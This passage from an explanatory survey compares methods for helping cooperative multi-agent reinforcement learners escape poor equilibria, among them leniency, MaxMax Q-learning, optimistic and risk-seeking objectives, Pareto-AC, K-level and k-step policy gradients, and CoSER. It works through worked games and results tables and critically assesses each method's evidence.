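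Palmer and Bloembergen adapted leniency to neural networks. Image-based tasks have too many states for a table of temperatures, so their version groups similar states and gives each group one temperature per action. Old data in the replay buffer were another difficulty. Using leniency to decide which experiences to store gave poor results, so the final version stores every experience with the leniency that applied when it occurred.

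In the max-of-two game, a fully lenient agent with enough experience would rate each action by its best case, as if it expected its partner to give the best reply. Leniency therefore shrinks the valley but doesn't remove it, so an agent that starts at 0 and follows the slope of its estimates still needs some randomness to cross it.

### When a high reward is only luck

Optimism helps if low rewards come from the partner's mistakes, but it can mislead the learner if high rewards come from chance. Suppose (B, B) in the climbing game gave 14 or 0 on a coin toss instead of always giving 7. A learner that never lowers its estimates would value B at 14 and prefer it to A, although A gives 11 whenever the partner also plays A.

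Hysteretic learning reduces this error, but its two learning rates need careful tuning. If the partner plays at random and both rates are small, direct calculation shows that both agents rank A first only when the rate for lowering estimates is between about 7 and 14 per cent of the rate for raising them. Below this range, at least one agent is misled by the coin toss. Above it, the −30 penalties have too much weight and agent 1 goes back to C.

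Lenient learning handles this better because its optimism fades separately for each action. Suppose both agents start by playing B because of a few lucky rewards of 14. As they repeat B, their leniency toward it runs out and their estimate falls toward the true average of 7. They have tried A less often, so their estimate for A can still be close to 11, and both have a reason to return to A.

Palmer and Bloembergen tested hysteretic and lenient networks on a task in which agents have to move an object together through narrow passages. The hysteretic networks did well when the rewards were fixed. When the rewards were random, a modified hysteretic network that was less optimistic near the end of each episode significantly outperformed the standard one, and the lenient network outperformed both.

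The drawback of leniency is that it requires storing more values and choosing more settings. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a lenient learner has to maintain a temperature alongside every value estimate. According to *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which proposes a competing method, the deep version also requires carefully choosing how fast leniency fades. Agents start averaging before they have coordinated if it fades too quickly, and keep pursuing rewards that came from luck if it fades too slowly.

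### MaxMax Q-learning

Zhu and colleagues designed MaxMax Q-learning (MMQ) for agents that never see each other's actions, even during training. In a game with changing states, an agent can still see some of its partner's influence, because the partner's action affects which state comes next. MMQ uses this to estimate what would have happened if the partner had acted well:

1. Two networks predict the 5th and 95th percentiles of each coordinate of the next state, given the current state and the agent's own action.
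2. The agent draws 15 candidate next states from between these bounds and adds the state that actually followed.
3. It scores each candidate by the predicted reward for getting there plus the discounted value of its own best action from there.
4. The highest score becomes the target for the agent's value estimate.

The name refers to the two maximums, one over next states and one over the agent's next actions. If the best candidate is always within a distance ε of the best state the partner could bring about, the error in the learned values is at most Kε/(1 − γ), where K depends on how smooth the rewards and values are. The proof assumes a deterministic environment. If chance also affects the next state, the maximum over next states can pick a lucky outcome that no partner could reliably produce.

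The percentile bounds exclude some states that the agent reaches only by rare luck, but they may also exclude those that depend on cooperation if the partner does its part in only 2 per cent of cases. The agent then considers these states only when it happens to replay one of those experiences.

In the *differential game*, each agent has a position between −1 and 1 and moves by up to 0.1 per step. With two agents, the reward depends on the distance of their joint position from (0, 0). The reward is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at a distance of 0.13. It stays at 0 until 0.6, rises to 0.3 at 0.8 and returns to 0 at 1. The central region covers only 1.3 per cent of the square of joint positions, while the lower-reward ring covers half of it.

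Each episode lasts 25 steps from a random start, so staying on the ring earns at most 7.5. The table gives the mean return over eight seeds with 95 per cent confidence intervals. I2Q is an earlier decentralised method that models ideal transitions directly.

| Method | Two agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| MMQ | 19.55 ± 0.16 | 20.44 ± 0.11 |
| Hysteretic DDPG | 19.47 ± 0.17 | 16.02 ± 3.97 |
| I2Q, original update schedule | 17.84 ± 3.01 | 16.91 ± 3.30 |
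| Independent DDPG | 14.67 ± 4.61 | 13.94 ± 4.27 |
| I2Q, critic-focused updates | 14.62 ± 4.23 | 2.98 ± 0.70 |

With two agents, MMQ did no better than hysteretic DDPG, a much simpler method. It did better with more agents, but Zhu and colleagues also widened the best region for larger teams. By direct calculation, that region's share of the joint positions rises from 1.3 per cent with two agents to 6.2 per cent with five. The result therefore doesn't show that MMQ can find a target whose share shrinks as the team grows, like the higher peak in the max-of-two game.

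The differential game is also easier because agents that move from the ring to the centre lose at most 0.3 per step on the way, whereas agents that leave the lower peak of the max-of-two game have to cross a valley 8.6 deep.

Zhu and colleagues' navigation tasks, which penalise an agent for entering a target area alone, are closer to the max-of-two problem. With a penalty of 0.2, MMQ's mean return was −15.66 and hysteretic DDPG's was −19.12. With a penalty of 0.5, MMQ fell only to −18.01, while hysteretic DDPG fell to −50.12 and the other baselines to about −60. This is good evidence that MMQ works well when failing to coordinate is heavily penalised. It also outperformed the baselines in a version of the differential game with random transitions and rewards, which its theory doesn't cover.

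MMQ wouldn't work on the max-of-two game without changes. The game has only one state, so the candidate next states are all identical and carry no information about the partner's action. The reward model takes only states as input, so it would predict the same reward for every joint action. Treating the joint action as the next state would fix this, but the agents would then have to see each other's actions.

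### Optimism as an objective

*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) adds optimism to MAPPO, a widely used multi-agent policy gradient method with a centralised critic. MAPPO makes an action more probable when its result is better than the critic's estimate and less probable when it is worse. The optimistic version clips these differences so that temporarily poor results don't hold an action back. Near (0, 0) in the max-of-two game, however, the actions that most often exceed the critic's estimate are slightly negative, so clipping alone wouldn't turn the agents toward the higher peak.

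Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build optimism into the objective. (Runyu Zhang led this work, and a different Zhang led the 2026 study of softmax learners.) In a one-step game, they replace the expected reward of a joint policy π with

V(π) = max over π̂ of { E[r under π̂] − KL(π̂ ‖ π)/β } = (1/β) log E[exp(βr) under π].

The first form uses a hypothetical, better joint policy π̂, with a penalty for departing from the agents' actual one. The second form is equivalent and easier to calculate. It averages exponentials of the reward, so high rewards count for more than low ones. V approaches the ordinary expected reward as β approaches 0, and the highest reward the agents' policies can produce as β grows.

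Each agent rates an action a1 by the average of exp(βQ(a1, a2))/β over its partner's current policy, then shifts probability toward the highest-rated actions. In the climbing game with a random partner, agent 1 rates A above C once β exceeds about 0.125.

The version that learns from samples requires deterministic transitions, and random rewards can distort its value estimates. It applies the exponential to each reward, whether the reward came from a good partner or from luck. Once β is above about 0.21, it assigns a higher value to a coin toss between 14 and 0 than to a guaranteed 11.

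To test the objective, Runyu Zhang and colleagues first calculated the ratings exactly in a small grid world where two agents each moved around a ring of four positions. The best outcome was for both to stay at position 2, but if one strayed to position 1 or 3, the reward was −10. Both staying at position 4 was a safer but worse equilibrium. Ordinary learners spent most of their time at (4, 4), and optimistic learners at (2, 2). Because the ratings were exact, the difference came from the objective rather than from better exploration.

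The second test was less convincing. Two agents had to balance a ball on a table, and the researchers ran each method with ten seeds.

| Method | Mean return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, β = 0.04 | 169.2 | 1.6 |
| Optimistic, β = 0.01 | 168.6 | 2.0 |
| Optimistic, β = 0.003 | 168.1 | 2.5 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 167.9 | 2.0 |
| Independent Q-learning | 167.1 | 4.1 |

The best optimistic method beat hysteretic learning by only 1.3, which could easily be chance with ten seeds per method. The paper nonetheless describes the optimistic methods as consistently better.

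The new objective doesn't remove poor equilibria. Runyu Zhang and colleagues prove that, among deterministic policies in games with finitely many states and actions, its stationary points are exactly the Nash equilibria. If an agent's partner never varies its action, the agent never sees a lucky match that optimism could build on. Two agents that always play −5 in the max-of-two game would therefore stay there.

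But optimism can change the direction of learning before the policies settle. Suppose both agents draw their actions from bell curves centred on 0, which goes beyond the paper's finite action sets. With β = 1, the exact optimistic gradient points toward the higher peak once the standard deviation exceeds about 1.1, while the ordinary gradient still points toward the lower peak at 1.5. At a standard deviation of 1.1, however, only about one joint action in several thousand has a positive reward, so agents that learn from samples could wait a long time for useful evidence. With β = 0.04, the best setting in the ball task, even the optimistic gradient points toward the lower peak at a standard deviation of 1.5.

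### Assuming that the partner will choose well

Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for *no-conflict games*, in which all agents have the same favourite outcomes. Each agent can therefore assume that its partners will do their part to reach such an outcome. Common-reward games are a special case of no-conflict games.

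The method, Pareto-AC, has a critic that estimates the value of every joint action. When agent 1 updates its policy, it rates each of its actions by

max over a2 of Q(a1, a2),

where an ordinary policy gradient would average over the partner's current behaviour. In the Stag Hunt, where hare has the better average against a random partner, the maximum makes stag worth 4 and hare 3, whatever the partner is currently doing. Both agents therefore shift toward stag.

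Pareto-AC also handles luck most cleanly, because its critic averages the rewards for each joint action and the maximum applies only to the partner's choice. In the climbing game with the coin toss, the critic learns that (B, B) is worth 7 on average, so A remains the better choice. Lenient and hysteretic learners can't separate luck from the partner's choice because they observe only their own actions.

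Christianos and colleagues report that Pareto-AC reached the best equilibrium in all 21 structurally distinct two-action no-conflict games and in three larger matrix games. MAPPO and MAA2C, a simpler actor-critic method, also have centralised critics, but theirs estimate the value of the situation rather than of each joint action. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* reports that methods such as MAA2C struggled in only three of the 21 games in the Pareto-AC study. This makes Pareto-AC's perfect score on those games less impressive, since the other 18 were easy for ordinary policy gradients too.

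The difference is clearer on harder tasks. MAPPO and MAA2C consistently settled on inferior outcomes in games such as climbing and in tasks where agents had to push a boulder together. Christianos and colleagues compared Pareto-AC with seven other algorithms on three larger tasks, and only Pareto-AC solved all three. Its main drawback is that the number of joint actions its critic has to cover grows rapidly with team size. An extension that splits the critic into smaller parts handles larger teams, but it came second to Pareto-AC in the tested games.

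In the max-of-two game, Pareto-AC's maximum over partner actions would produce the same best-case ratings as full leniency, so agents starting at 0 would again need some randomness to cross the valley. The algorithm would also need a way to search continuous partner actions, and its critic would need data from the narrow hill.

### Responding to the partner's next step

Two agents that update at the same time each respond to a policy that the other is about to change. Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, correct for this by having each agent respond to its partner's next policy. If θ1 and θ2 are the agents' current parameters and η is the step size, agent 1 calculates

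θ1⁽ᵏ⁾ = θ1 + η ∇₁J(θ1, θ2⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾),

and agent 2 does the same with the roles swapped. Here θ2⁽⁰⁾ is agent 2's current policy, so k = 1 is an ordinary policy gradient. At k = 2, each agent responds to the policy that its partner would have after an ordinary update. However large k is, each agent still moves only one gradient step from where it started.

Reddi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two agents trying to meet on a plane. Ordinary updates aim each agent at where the other was previously heading. With more levels, their directions become consistent and the agents head straight for each other.

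This method coordinates the agents' steps, but it gives them no way to leave a local maximum. Its convergence theorem covers starts near a local Nash equilibrium, and both peaks of the max-of-two game are local Nash equilibria. On the broad hill, neither agent's slope depends on what its partner does, so deterministic agents would follow the same path to (−5, −5) at every level k.

The method did well on tasks where the timing of updates matters more. In tests on 11 simulated battles based on the video game StarCraft II, with ten seeds each, a two-level version of MAPPO matched or beat the other methods on nine and was the only one to win every time in two. A two-level version of FACMAC, another actor-critic method, matched or beat its baselines in all eight battles of a related benchmark and had the best final results on four robot tasks.

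Two levels gave most of the benefit, although agents in one robot or battle setting needed more levels to find a better policy. The computation per update grows roughly in proportion to the number of levels. None of these tasks isolates a choice between a good and a bad equilibrium, so the scores are weak evidence that the method helps agents escape a bad one.

### Trying a joint plan for several steps

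Policy gradients with k steps have a similar name but address a different problem. DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, show that an ordinary gradient can miss a plan that helps only if the agents follow it for several steps. If a policy that always chooses action L is changed to give action R a tiny probability ε, it chooses R twice with probability about ε² and three times with probability about ε³. These terms vanish from the slope as ε approaches 0, so the gradient in effect measures a single use of R followed by a return to L. The softmax example from 2026 has a similar problem, but there the rare event is both agents trying a new action together.

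The k-step method treats a policy as a probability distribution over joint plans. Each plan specifies what every agent will do in every situation that agent can distinguish. During training, the agents draw a plan and follow it for k steps before drawing another, so the gradient can reflect the benefits of sustained use. At the end of training, the agents draw one plan, and each keeps its own part.

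DeWeese and Qu demonstrate this with two agents that each hold a number, 0 or 1, and see only their own. If both choose 0, they earn 3, and if both choose 1, they earn 10. The team loses 5 for each agent that changes its number. Future rewards count for 10 per cent less with each step. Averaged over the starting states, always choosing 1 is worth 95.8 and always choosing 0 is worth 24.2. However, always choosing 0 is a stationary point of the ordinary gradient.

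When both agents hold 0, staying there forever is worth 30. If they both switch to 1, they earn 10 but lose 10 for the change, and they lose another 10 if they then return to 0. Trying the switch for one step before returning lowers the total value by 12, and trying it for two steps lowers it by 4.8, but trying it for three steps raises it by 1.68. Three steps is also the shortest trial for which switching is better when averaged over all the states that the agents visit. The k-step gradient can therefore leave the poor policy only when k is at least 3.

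In a second example, two agents must walk away from a pair of nearby buttons to reach a more rewarding pair. The agents have 576 deterministic joint plans, and the method needs k = 7 to escape. DeWeese and Qu calculated the gradients exactly in these small examples and left larger experiments to future work.

They also prove that every stationary point comes close to the best deterministic plan as k grows. The gap in value is at most 8γᵏG/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and G is the largest possible reward or cost in one step. This bound can be very loose. In the number-matching example, it is 800 × 0.9ᵏ, which doesn't rule out the poor policy until k reaches 23, although that policy stops being a stationary point at k = 3.

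A longer trial wouldn't help in the max-of-two game, which ends after one joint action. This would be true even if the game were repeated, since the average reward for a joint action is the same however long the agents keep playing it. The distribution over joint plans would be the useful part of the method. With one adjustable probability for each pair of actions, it becomes the central controller whose objective has no lower peak. It could leave (0, 0) even with k = 1, but it would have to store and test a large number of pairs. In the number-matching game, by contrast, the one-step gradient already accounts for both agents switching together and still fails, because the benefit is delayed.

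### Sampling joint actions more evenly

Agents can also learn the worse action when the true gradient points toward the better one but their data are unrepresentative. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies*, by Corrado and Hanna, illustrates this with a game in which both agents get 12 if they both choose A and 2 if they both choose B. If they choose differently, the agent that chose A gets 0 and the other gets 6. Against a partner who picks at random, A averages 6 and B averages 4, so both agents should shift toward A.

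Suppose they play four rounds to estimate these averages. One agent plays A, B, A, B and the other plays B, A, B, A. Each has tried both actions equally often, but A always earned 0 and B always earned 6, so both agents shift toward B. If they choose at random, the probability that all four rounds are mismatches is 1 in 16.

Balancing each agent's own actions doesn't prevent this, since both agents' actions were perfectly balanced in the example. Corrado and Hanna's method, CoSER, uses a central controller during data collection to make joint actions more likely if they have come up less often than the agents' policies imply. The agents still learn separate policies and act without the controller afterwards.

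With fixed policies, CoSER needed 30 to 50 per cent fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach the same accuracy. The researchers then trained MAPPO agents with 100 seeds per task, comparing CoSER with ordinary sampling and with MA-PROPS, which corrects each agent's sampling separately. The gains are in percentage points of the final success rate, relative to ordinary sampling.

| Task | CoSER | MA-PROPS |
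|---|---|---|
| Grid world where both agents must reach a corner together | +15 | −20 |
| Pushing a boulder together | +19 | No improvement |
| Collecting food together | +10 | Slight improvement |

CoSER was also the only method that consistently found the best outcome in the hardest matrix games. But Corrado and Hanna had altered many of the rewards so that the true gradient favoured cooperation. For example, they cut the penalty in the climbing game from 30 to 3 and set the one in the penalty game to 7, just below the level at which the safe action looks better with a random partner.

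At (0, 0) in the max-of-two game, the true gradient points toward the lower peak, so better sampling could even hurt by removing the occasional error that pushes the agents toward the higher one. CoSER could help agents that start on the narrow hill, where the true gradient leads to the higher peak of 10 but noisy data might push them across the boundary. Corrado and Hanna tested only discrete actions, although they outline a version for continuous ones.

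The table lists what each remedy changes and how close its tests came to the max-of-two game.

| Remedy | What it changes | Tested on the max-of-two game? |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient learning | How often a low reward reduces an action's estimated value | Only on the three-agent version |
| MaxMax Q-learning | Which next state an agent uses to value its action | No, but on another game with a narrow best region |
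| Optimistic MAPPO | How much a disappointing result counts against an action | No |
| Risk-seeking optimism | The objective, which gives high rewards extra weight | No |
| Pareto-AC | Which partner action an agent assumes when it updates | No |
| K-level policy gradients | Which version of the partner's policy each step responds to | No |
| k-step policy gradients | How long the agents try a joint plan before drawing another | No |
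| Adaptive sampling (CoSER) | Which joint actions the agents try while collecting data | No |
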